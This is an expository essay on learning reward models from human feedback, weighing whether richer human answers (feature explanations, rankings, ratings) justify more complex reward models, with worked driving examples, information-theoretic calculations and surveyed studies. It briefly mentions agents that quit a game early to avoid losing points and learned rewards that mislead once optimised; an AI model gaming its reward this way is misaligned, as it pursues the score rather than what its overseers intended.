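# Do richer human answers justify more complex reward models?

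## How a reward model is learned from human answers

A reward model is a function that scores behaviour or text by how much people want it. A computer learns the function from people's answers about examples, and the scores then guide a machine such as a robot arm, a car or a chatbot. When the scores are used to train the machine by trial and error, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace its modern form to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 to infer a goal from people's preferences between behaviours. The procedure is now a standard step in training large language models.

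Engineers learn rewards because hand-written ones so often go wrong. The same survey mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Demonstrations are an alternative, but people find a robot arm hard to steer, and they don't always act as they would like a machine to act. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites an earlier finding by Basu and Dragan that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but actually want it to drive more defensively.

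Most systems show a person two examples and ask which is better. People could also say which feature decided their choice, say how strong their preference is, rank several options, or explain their choice in words. Whether these richer answers allow, or even require, a more complex model of what people want depends on how a learner infers a reward from an answer.

### Trajectories, features and rewards

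Take a car whose driving style is to match its passenger's wishes. One drive is a trajectory: a sequence of states (where the car and its neighbours are, how fast they move) and of actions (steering, braking). A feature is a measured property of the drive. Basu and colleagues used seven, among them the distance to the lane's centre, the distance to other cars, and speed. A reward function turns the features into a number, and the simplest kind is linear:

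r = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the list of feature values at one moment, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, that express how much the passenger cares about it. The total reward for a drive is R = θ · Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ over the whole drive. Learning the reward means finding θ.

Suppose only two features matter, speed and the gap to other cars, and there are three ways to deal with a slow car ahead. A cautious passenger has a weight of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on the gap, and a hurried passenger has these weights reversed.

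| Drive | Speed | Gap | Reward, cautious | Reward, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overtakes at once and cuts in close | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B: stays behind | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C: waits for more room, then overtakes | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A linear reward is linear in its features, not necessarily in the raw measurements. It can represent a passenger who likes a moderate speed if the designer supplies a feature that peaks at that speed. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) does this with the feature −(v − 1)², which is highest when the speed v equals a target of 1. But a linear reward cannot make up for a missing feature. It also cannot let the worth of one feature depend on another unless the designer adds a feature that combines them. For example, it needs a combined feature to represent a passenger who minds speed only when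 another car is close.

A neural network can learn terms of this sort from the answers. Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written driving features and added a fifth, computed by a small network from the car's position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries for training and validation, then 75 more for testing. The extra feature raised prediction accuracy for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best, which suggests that the network helped mainly where those features missed something. Further learned features were redundant.

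Reward models for language models don't use a hand-written list. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction, in which engineers take a trained language model and add a linear layer on top that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The set of reward functions a learner can represent is its model class, and this one is enormous compared with two weights for a car. This flexibility requires more data. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, describes a choice between highly structured rewards, such as linear ones, and looser rewards that need vastly more examples.

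### From rewards to answers

The passenger never states θ, so the learner has to infer it from answers to queries. A query is one question together with the examples shown and the answers allowed. A comparison is a query that asks only which of two examples the person prefers. To learn anything from an answer, the learner needs an answer model, which is an assumption about how probable each answer is given the person's true reward.

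For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(B) − R(A)]))

For the cautious passenger, the difference in reward between B and A is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the probability of the answer "B" is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. This passenger will therefore pick the drive they like less about one time in four. That happens more often the closer the two rewards are, and when the rewards are equal, both answers are equally likely. Researchers in both robotics and language modeling use this formula, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still uses it to model human preference.

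The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best option from the full set, then the best of what remains, and so on, each time with a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. For three drives,

P(B, then C, then A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))] × exp(R(C)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(C))]

With the cautious passenger's rewards, the first factor is 12.18 / 24.05 = 0.51 and the second is 7.39 / 11.87 = 0.62, so the probability of the whole ranking is 0.32. Guessing at random among the six possible orders would give 0.17. With only two options, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry again, as *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) notes.

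People differ in how reliably they answer, so many versions of both formulas multiply every reward by a number β, the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the answers are random. As β grows, mistakes become rarer, and at infinity the person always picks the option with the higher reward. In a pilot study with a few real users, Basu and colleagues estimated β at 1.6 when users only answered comparisons and at 5.65 when they also had to say which feature decided their choice. In the example, where the rewards differ by 1, these values would mean 83% and 99.6% correct answers. The cause of the difference is uncertain. Users felt that the extra question helped them compare, but the algorithm also picked different pairs of drives for the two conditions, and the pairs in the second may have been easier to tell apart.

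### From answers to weights

One way to run the answer model backwards is Bayesian. The learner keeps a belief, a probability for every candidate θ, and after each answer it multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability that this candidate gave to the answer:

new belief(θ) ∝ old belief(θ) × P(answer | θ, query)

Suppose there are three candidates, each starting with probability 1/3: cautious (0.25, 0.75), balanced (0.5, 0.5) and hurried (0.75, 0.25). The passenger compares A with B and answers "B". With β = 1, the probability of this answer is 0.73 under the cautious candidate, 0.50 under the balanced one and 0.27 under the hurried one. Multiplying each candidate's starting probability by the probability of the answer, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives new probabilities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. A second "B" on a similar pair of drives would change them to 0.62,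 0.29 and 0.08. No candidate's probability ever reaches zero, because any answer may have been a mistake.

Maximum likelihood, the other common method, keeps only the single θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Among the three candidates, it would select "cautious" after the first answer, without recording how weak the evidence was. If the weights could take any value, a single answer of "B" would become ever more probable as the weight on the gap grew relative to the weight on speed. The estimate would therefore grow without bound unless other answers contradicted that one or the weights were limited.

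Maximum likelihood is still the standard method for neural rewards. The training program adjusts the network to reduce the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the Bradley–Terry curve. If the network scores B one point above A, this loss is 0.31 when the person preferred B and 1.31 when the person preferred A. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains why neural rewards are trained this way. Computing a full belief over θ becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, while training a network by gradient descent usually produces a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty.

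A belief also helps choose the next query. In the example, A against B is a good question because the cautious and hurried candidates imply opposite answers. If all candidates implied the same answer, the question would not help distinguish between them. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the computer construct pairs of drives so that the answer would rule out as much of the space of candidates as possible. This method reached the desired reward faster than queries not chosen this way. Other learners maximise information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty, but a query with high information gain can still be a poor one to ask a person. Katz and colleagues show a query produced by this method in which the passenger must choose between a car that crashes repeatedly and a car that leaves the road and reverses. They preferred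 to pick two plausible but different weight vectors and show the best drive for each.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

A property of the reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would reveal it. Some properties are not identifiable, and the simplest example is a constant added to every reward. If we add 10 to the reward of all three drives, the cautious passenger's rewards become 11.5, 12.5 and 12. The difference between B and A is still 1, so the probability of "B" is still 0.73. The ranking also keeps its probability of 0.32, because the factor e¹⁰ cancels from every fraction. For language models, the constant can differ between prompts, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless for their purpose, because all rewards that differ only in this way lead to the same best behaviour.

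*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity vanishes if the person can compare fragments of any length, even an empty one. A constant added to the reward of every moment raises a ten-second fragment by more than a five-second one and leaves the empty fragment at zero, so it changes some comparisons. Similarly, if every drive shown to the passenger keeps to the right lane, the learner cannot infer from any number of answers how much the passenger values that lane, and needs to ask a different question.

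Skalse and colleagues also prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who makes mistakes reveals more about their reward function than one who makes none. A cautious passenger who never errs ranks B over C over A every time, whether the reward of B is 2.5 or 100. One who sometimes errs picks B over A 73% of the time, and from that frequency the learner can calculate that the two rewards differ by exactly 1. This result depends heavily on three assumptions: the same comparison is repeated many times, errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, and β is known. β must be known because comparisons reveal only the product of β and the reward difference, so a reliable passenger with mild preferences and an erratic one with strong preferences could give the same answers.

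### Testing a learned reward

The easiest test is to hold back some of the answers and count how many the learned reward predicts, as Katz and colleagues did with their 75 test queries. This measures how well the reward compares drives, but the car will use it to find the drive that scores highest. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that, because of this difference, the resulting behaviour can be worse than expected from the test accuracy.

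Regret is the true reward of the best possible drive minus the true reward of the drive that scores highest under the learned model, usually averaged over several road situations. Errors in θ therefore add to regret only when they change which drive the car chooses. If the passenger is cautious but the learner has settled on the hurried weights, the car will choose A when B was best, and the regret is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. If the learner has instead arrived at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B still scores highest and the regret is zero, even though these weights are well off the true 0.25 and 0.75.

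Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce behaviour with large regret. Optimisation pushes the machine towards behaviour unlike the examples that people judged, where the model's scores may be badly wrong. More reassuringly, they also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case.

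Researchers can calculate regret only if they know the true reward, which they do in a simulation but never with a real passenger. In studies with people, they instead ask each participant to choose between the behaviours that result from two learned rewards. Basu and colleagues did this with ten participants and ten road situations, and participants chose the drives learned from the richer queries 74% of the time. Participants could prefer one drive even if both were bad, so they also rated every drive separately, on questions such as whether they would like to ride in that car.

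## Three claims about richer answers and richer models

In the study by Basu and colleagues, participants preferred the car that had learned from richer answers, even though its reward model was no more complex than the other car's. This result is a reason to ask people for more than a comparison, but it doesn't show whether the extra answers would also have supported a more complex model. The two questions are easy to confuse because "richer" can describe both answers and models.

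### Two senses of "richer"

An answer is richer when it can take more values and those values depend on the person's reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a comparison has three values (better, worse, equal) and a rating has ten. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies answers as binary, discrete or infinite. Infinite answers include a push on a robot's arm, which can have any strength and direction.

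The number of possible values only sets an upper limit on how much an answer can reveal about θ. A passenger who rates every drive either 3 or 8 on a ten-point scale is in effect giving a binary answer. If the passenger also reported the colour of the other car, the answer would have more possible values but reveal nothing more about θ.

A model is richer when its model class is larger. It may have more features, or combine them nonlinearly. It may contain several reward functions for different people, or a reward that changes over time, as when a driver loses patience behind a slow car. Each addition gives the learner more parameters to estimate.

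Researchers have tried all four pairings of simple or rich human answers with simple or rich reward models. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues tried the most ambitious pairing in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, using linked series of comparisons to learn two driving rewards and the switches between them.

| | Comparisons | Richer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | Sadigh and colleagues: weights on driving features | Basu and colleagues: the same kind of weights, plus a question about the deciding feature |
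| More complex reward | Katz and colleagues: an extra feature computed by a neural network | Basu, Bıyık and colleagues: two rewards and the switches between them |

### Efficiency, identification and justification

The efficiency claim is that a learner reaches the same model with fewer queries when the answers are richer. Suppose the passenger from the earlier example compares A with B, answers "B", and adds that the gap to other cars decided it. In Basu and colleagues' answer model, a passenger is more likely to name a feature when the drives differ more in it and when it has more weight. A and B differ by 2 in both speed and gap, so with β = 1 a cautious passenger names the gap with probability 0.73, which happens to equal the probability of choosing B. The learner's belief in the cautious, balanced and hurried candidates moves to 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08, the same as after two separate answers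 of "B".

One richer query has therefore replaced two comparisons, but it saves the passenger time only if naming the feature is quicker than making a second comparison. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that the amount of feedback depends on both the number of queries and the time spent on each.

The identification claim is that a learner can recover some models from richer answers that it could never recover from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues make such claims exact by defining one kind of data as no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data of the first kind also produce the same data of the second. A ranking of three drives contains all three comparisons between them, so rankings are never more ambiguous than comparisons, but they can be equally ambiguous.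 If a single passenger follows the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce formulas with a known β, unlimited comparisons already reveal every difference between the rewards, so rankings improve only efficiency.

Rankings do reveal more than pairwise comparisons when there are two kinds of passenger. Suppose half the answers come from cautious passengers and half from hurried ones, with no record of who gave which. The cautious ones choose B over A 73% of the time and the hurried ones 27%, which averages to 50%. The other two pairs also average to 50%. A single passenger who liked all three drives equally would produce the same figures, so no number of comparisons between these drives can tell the two cases apart. Rankings can, because the indifferent passenger would put C in the middle 33.3% of the time and the mixed group would do so 38.6% of the time. More generally, *Open Problems and Fundamental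 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 proof by Zhao, Piech and Xia that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context. A record of who gave each answer would provide such context.

The justification claim is that, given richer answers, the more complex model is the better choice. This depends on the data a learner actually has, so it can be false even when the identification claim is true. The learner would need about 650 rankings of these three drives to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 33.3% and 38.6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 50 rankings, a model with two reward functions would mostly be fitting noise. If passengers never made mistakes, the mixed group would put C in the middle every time, and a few rankings would be enough. The real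 preferences may also be simpler than the model allows. When Basu, Bıyık and colleagues tried their method on ten people, the average rewards under each person's two learned functions differed by only 6% to 12%.

### What the justification claim requires

The claim rests on four premises:

1. The answer carries information that a comparison lacks.
2. That information bears on the parameters that the complex model adds.
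3. People can give it accurately and at a tolerable cost.
4. With the data at hand, the added complexity improves predictions.

Richer answers can make learning more efficient without meeting this requirement. They may add information only about parameters that the simple model already has, so learning can become much faster without giving any reason to adopt a bigger model.

For example, suppose the reward for the three drives includes a combined feature, speed × gap, with weight κ, for a passenger who values speed more when there is room. The feature's value is 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. It adds 3κ to the rewards of both A and B, so κ does not affect which of them the passenger prefers. Nor does κ affect which feature the passenger names, because A and B have the same value of the combined feature. The answer "B, because of the gap" is still worth two comparisons for learning the weights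 on speed and gap, but it gives no information about κ. A plain comparison of B with C does depend on κ. For the cautious passenger, the reward of C minus the reward of B is κ − 0.5.

Even a correct κ may not improve the car's choice. As long as κ is below 0.5, the cautious passenger likes B best, so a car that ignores κ chooses correctly. If κ is really zero but a few mistaken answers lead the learner to estimate it at 0.6, the car will choose C, and the regret is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. The bigger model then does worse than the smaller one, even though it includes the smaller one as a special case.

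Adding another kind of answer will not necessarily supply the missing information. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone when each resolves something the other leaves open. But most of the kinds they studied have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays fixed. They suggest gathering data in several environments instead. This fits the example, where asking about a different pair of drives would have helped the learner more than getting a longer answer about the same pair.

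### What people can say, and at what cost

A 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues addresses the premise about accuracy and effort. It sorts the problems of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into tractable ones and fundamental ones, which no method could overcome and still be a form of RLHF. The survey classes an "unavoidable tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback" as fundamental. Efficiency here refers more to how much effort each answer takes and how reliable it is than to the number of queries.

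On their account, every kind of answer has its own weakness. Ratings express how good something is, but people calibrate them poorly, find them harder to give than comparisons, and are influenced by the order of the examples. Sorting examples into categories is easy, but if none of the categories fits, the learner may misinterpret the choice. Corrections take effort and skill. Language conveys the most per answer, but people use words imprecisely and differently across cultures. When the survey appeared, researchers had used language to infer rewards in other settings but, according to Casper and colleagues, not yet for large language models.

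Comparisons lose information about how strong a preference is, which the survey illustrates with two types of action. Type A is worth 1, and the evaluator always recognises this. The evaluator judges type B to be worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60% and judges it to be 0. An evaluator who always picks the option that looks better will choose A 60% of the time, although the average for B is 4. Ratings would show B's higher average. The result of the comparisons also depends on how reliably the evaluator chooses. With Bradley–Terry errors and β = 1, the evaluator would pick A over a B that looks worthless only 73% of the time, so A would win only about 44% of all comparisons.

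The survey uses cases to argue for the trade-off but does not measure it, so how steep it is remains an empirical question. Sometimes it seems mild. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked people which features mattered to their choices and found no significant increase in effort over plain comparisons. The extra question may still have taken some effort, but the result counts against the idea that richer answers are always much harder to give. However, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (October 2026) still describes binary ratings as quick and easy but requiring more queries.

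### The case for comparisons and plenty of data

Even if comparisons carry little information, one could argue that a learner can simply collect more of them or choose them better. The strongest recent support comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on choices between two responses. Their algorithm updated both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 choices, and used its uncertainty about the reward to decide which responses to show. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that had used 200,000. The team expects a thousandfold gain at one million choices, but that figure is an extrapolation.

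Making the reward model more complex, by replacing its final linear layer with a small neural network, did not help the three algorithms that ignored uncertainty. The best algorithm used a set of these networks to estimate uncertainty and so pick better questions. The justification claim leaves out this use of complexity, which needed no human answers richer than a choice between two responses.

Instead of people, the experiment used a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, to generate the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and to evaluate the results. The answer model was therefore correct by construction, and every choice came from a single reward function. The experiment is good evidence that better-chosen comparisons reduce the data needed under those conditions, but it could not have revealed a failure of identification.

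Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that if the model class contains a set of rewards that reproduces people's choice probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, then with enough data the usual training method recovers those probabilities for the pairs the data covers. Otherwise, training finds the closest approximation the model class allows, and more data of the same kind will not improve on it.

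A reward model can also fit the comparisons perfectly and still miss what passengers want. The mixed group of passengers chooses each drive half the time in every pair, so equal rewards for all three drives fit exactly. Those rewards imply that the passengers have no preference, when every one of them does. This mistake is harmless if the car must drive the same way for everyone, because each drive has an average reward of 2 across the group. But a car that could adapt to whoever is on board would miss a chance to give each passenger a reward of 2.5.

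A robot that can ask only a few questions can also give the person more information instead of asking for more. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot directs comparisons at the features it is unsure about and tells the person which features to attend to. The person still answers with a plain comparison. In simulation, the targeting alone beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when queries were few. In a study with people, targeting the comparisons and telling people which features to attend to each improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

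### The case for a simpler model

Others draw the opposite conclusion from richer answers, that the learner can leave out whatever people don't say matters. Peng and colleagues kept the reward linear and treated any feature that a person did not mention as irrelevant to that choice. For example, suppose two mushrooms are each described by two numbers, and someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first number. They should still prefer the first mushroom if the second numbers were swapped, so the learner can add (0, 2) preferred to (10, 1) to its data without asking. With five unmentioned features there are 31 ways to swap some or all of them, so one explained choice can yield 31 extra comparisons. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from the choices alone did.

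Simple rewards also have practical advantages. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) points out that linear models are easier to store, interpret and compare than neural ones. Its method learns features from the actions people take while exploring what a robot can do, and a linear reward over those features models people's preferences well. However, this moves some of the complexity from the reward into the features.

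A linear reward also assumes that a preference breaks down into preferences about features, and Peng and colleagues give a counterexample. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. If asked which of those features decided the choice, this person would give either no answer or a misleading one. The learner needs a new feature, the kind of ball, and then plain comparisons are enough to learn its weight.

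## How much information one answer carries

The claim that richer human answers justify more complex reward models assumes that a richer answer carries information that a comparison lacks. Information theory measures such differences in bits. An answer carries one bit if it settles a yes-or-no question for which the learner thought both answers equally likely.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

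H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

In the running example, the learner starts with three equally likely candidates for the passenger's weights (cautious, balanced and hurried), so the entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. When the passenger compares A with B and answers "B", the probabilities become 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the entropy falls to 1.478 bits. The answer "A" would have lowered it by the same amount. The expected information gain of a query is the average fall in entropy over the possible answers, here 0.107 bits. An equivalent formula is

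information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the passenger's answer. It is 1 bit here because "A" and "B" are equally likely across the three candidates. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the weights. It is 0.84 bits for a cautious or hurried passenger and 1 bit for a balanced one, or 0.893 bits on average. Most of the 1 bit of uncertainty in this comparison is therefore noise. If passengers never made mistakes, the gain would be 0.67 bits rather than 1, because a balanced passenger likes A and B equally and would still pick at random.

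A comparison yields at most 1 bit of information. With seven features, the number Basu and colleagues used, naming the deciding one adds at most log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits. Six drives have 720 possible orders, so ranking them yields at most log₂ 720 = 9.5 bits. A query reaches its limit only if the learner considers all answers equally likely beforehand and the weights fully determine the person's answer.

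*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows how far the information in an inattentive person's answers can fall below the limit. When β is small, the information gained from a comparison shrinks roughly with the square of β. In the example, halving β cuts the gain from 0.107 to 0.029 bits. Answers can therefore split evenly, with an entropy of 1 bit, either because the options are equally good or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice, as when a fluent chatbot response contains a subtle error.

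Xing also calculated the information in real answers from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time the person took to answer carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, without extra effort from the person. These figures may not apply to preferences, where there is no correct answer to perceive.

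### Information gain and volume removal

A learner that chooses its own queries needs a rule for comparing them. Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal, which picks the query whose answer is expected to reduce the candidates' total probability the most, before the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When the passenger answers "B", the three candidates' probabilities fall from 1/3 each to 0.24, 0.17 and 0.09. These add up to 0.5, so the answer has removed half of the total.

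Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in this rule in *Asking Easy Questions*. If the learner shows the same drive twice, each answer has a probability of 0.5 under every candidate, so any answer again removes half of the total. A choice between two options can't remove more than half on average, so a pair of identical drives is one of the best possible queries under this rule. But rescaling then restores the old belief exactly, so the information gain is zero. Volume removal works in practice because the search for the best query tends to stop at another pair that is only locally best.

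Even when the two options differ, the difference may be too small to see. In one example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. A correct answer would rule out half the range of speeds, but hardly anyone could give one. Information gain avoids such queries because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the learner's. It therefore favours queries that the person can answer confidently but the learner cannot predict.

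Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn linear rewards. Simulated users picked the worse option less often under information gain than under volume removal, and slightly less often than with random queries. The improvement was clearest in the early queries. The learner also approached the true weights faster under information gain in all four tasks.

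Adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further. With the setting used in the simulations, a cautious passenger would choose B over A 73% of the time and A 27% without this option. With it, the passenger would choose B 50% of the time, "about equal" 38% and A 12%. In the running example, this small addition raises the information gain from 0.107 to 0.125 bits.

The team then tested both rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule per task. The researchers could not tell which answers were wrong, so they asked how easy each choice was. Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those queries.

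Researchers still use this rule, for instance in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). But the rule produces easy queries only if the answer model is right about what people find easy. The same rule produced the choice between two terrible drives that Katz and colleagues reported.

A learner can also gain information that doesn't affect what the machine does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. Only two routes could be the best, and both pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to reduce its uncertainty about the whole reward would ask about all four. The paper's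 method instead selects the two plausible plans whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then chooses the query expected to give the most information about that difference. It works with ratings as well as comparisons.

### Information per minute

Ranking six drives takes about as much work as ten comparisons. Six drives have 720 possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number remaining, so nine comparisons can separate only 512. The ranking carries up to 9.5 bits, and ten separate comparisons could carry up to 10 bits for roughly the same effort. Ranking does save viewing time, because the person watches six drives once each instead of the twenty needed for ten comparisons of fresh pairs.

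How long an answer takes can depend more on viewing time than on the kind of answer. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading, and a comparison required roughly twice as much reading.

Reducing the number of queries also does not necessarily reduce annotation time by the same proportion. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) describes an algorithm that chose which pairs of medical images to show until it could put all 50 in order. One annotator made 206 comparisons and another made 211, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 1,225. The number of comparisons fell to about a sixth, but total time fell only to about two fifths, from 25.1 to 10.6 minutes, because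 each comparison took about 3 seconds instead of 1.2. The algorithm, like other sorting methods, may have mainly paired images of similar quality, which are harder to tell apart.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. Its learner classified words as positive or negative, which is simpler than learning a reward, but it used a linear score and the Plackett–Luce model. The team timed real people on each kind of query, then used simulated annotators, based on crowdsourced word scores, to count how many answers the learner needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

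| Query | Upper limit (bits) | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word as positive or negative | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive (or most negative) of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Rankings cut the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking a single word saved slightly more time, and both methods clearly beat plain labels. Each extra word in the set added 4.4 seconds to a ranking and 0.6 seconds to a pick. The team estimated that the gain per second from picks was highest with three words, while for rankings it was still rising at ten, the largest set they considered. With a different interface and different response times, the best query could be a pick from only two words.

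Bıyık and colleagues choose queries by subtracting each query's cost from its expected information gain. They prove that the learner should stop asking once every available query's cost exceeds its expected information gain.

### Picking a winner from a larger set

Picking the best of six drives is much quicker than ranking them and has an upper limit of 2.6 bits instead of 1, but a larger set can lower the gain. Suppose the passenger in the running example sees all three drives and names only the best.

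| Answer | Upper limit (bits) | Gain with β = 1 | Gain without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of A and B | 1 | 0.107 | 0.67 |
| Best of A, B and C | 1.58 | 0.074 | 0.86 |
| Full ranking of A, B and C | 2.58 | 0.125 | 1.12 |

Cautious and hurried passengers are both 31% likely to name C, so that answer doesn't help distinguish them. Any other answer is exactly as informative as a comparison of A with B. Adding C therefore makes the question less informative on average than asking about A and B alone. If passengers made no mistakes, neither type would ever name C, and the larger set would help.

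Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, prove a general result of this kind. Their learner has to rank n items, each with an unknown score, from answers that follow the Plackett–Luce model. In each round it chooses a set of k items, guided by the earlier answers, and learns which one the person likes best. It must return a ranking that, with probability at least 1 − δ, puts no two items in the wrong order unless their scores are within ε of each other. Whatever the value of k, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to

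(n / ε²) × ln(n / δ)

Asking for the best of twenty items is therefore no better than asking for the better of two, except perhaps by a constant factor. Saha and Gopalan's intuition is that the name of a winner among k items carries at most log₂ k bits, which grows slowly with k, while a good item is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. If the person instead ranks their top m items, each answer carries about m times as much information, and the number of rounds needed falls by a factor of m.

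The paper's algorithm reaches both bounds. It first finds a strong item, then includes that item in every group of k and counts how often each of the others beats it. This works because, in the Plackett–Luce model, the odds between two items do not depend on what else is in the set. If a third option changes how people compare the first two, the counts will be misleading.

The claim that no method can do better also has limits. It means that some set of scores forces this many rounds in the worst case, and it covers only algorithms that treat items the same regardless of their labels. It also concerns a list of separate items, and estimating weights that all items share is a different problem with its own bounds.

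Other work agrees on the main point and adds two exceptions. *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2018) derives a tight lower bound for ranking a whole list under the same answer model. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) shows that larger sets do not improve the worst case for an exact ranking either, but do help when mistakes are negligible. Ranking n items from sets of m then takes a number of queries proportional to n log n / log m, so choices from sets of eight would need about a third as many queries as pairs. The paper also cites a proof that larger sets can help when the learner only has to find the top few items. This second exception matters for a car, where the goal is to find the best drive and not to rank all the bad ones.

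The m-fold saving is in the number of rounds, not the time they take. In the word experiment, the time to rank a set grew almost in proportion to its size. If the same holds for drives, a full ranking of m drives replaces about m comparisons but takes about m times as long as one comparison, so any advantage per minute depends on constant factors that the theory omits.

### What unlimited comparisons can reach

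The number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to what a kind of feedback can achieve in the long run. A demonstration, in which the person shows the machine what to do, has far more possible values than a comparison. Yet *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited answers, comparisons leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do. It proves the same for corrections, in which the person improves on what the machine did, and for emergency stops.

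In the proofs, every kind of feedback counts as a set of comparisons. A demonstration implies that the drive shown is at least as good as every other drive from the same starting point. A correction compares two drives with the same start, and an emergency stop compares halting with carrying on. A plain comparison can involve any two drives, so the full set of plain comparisons includes all of these and can include others.

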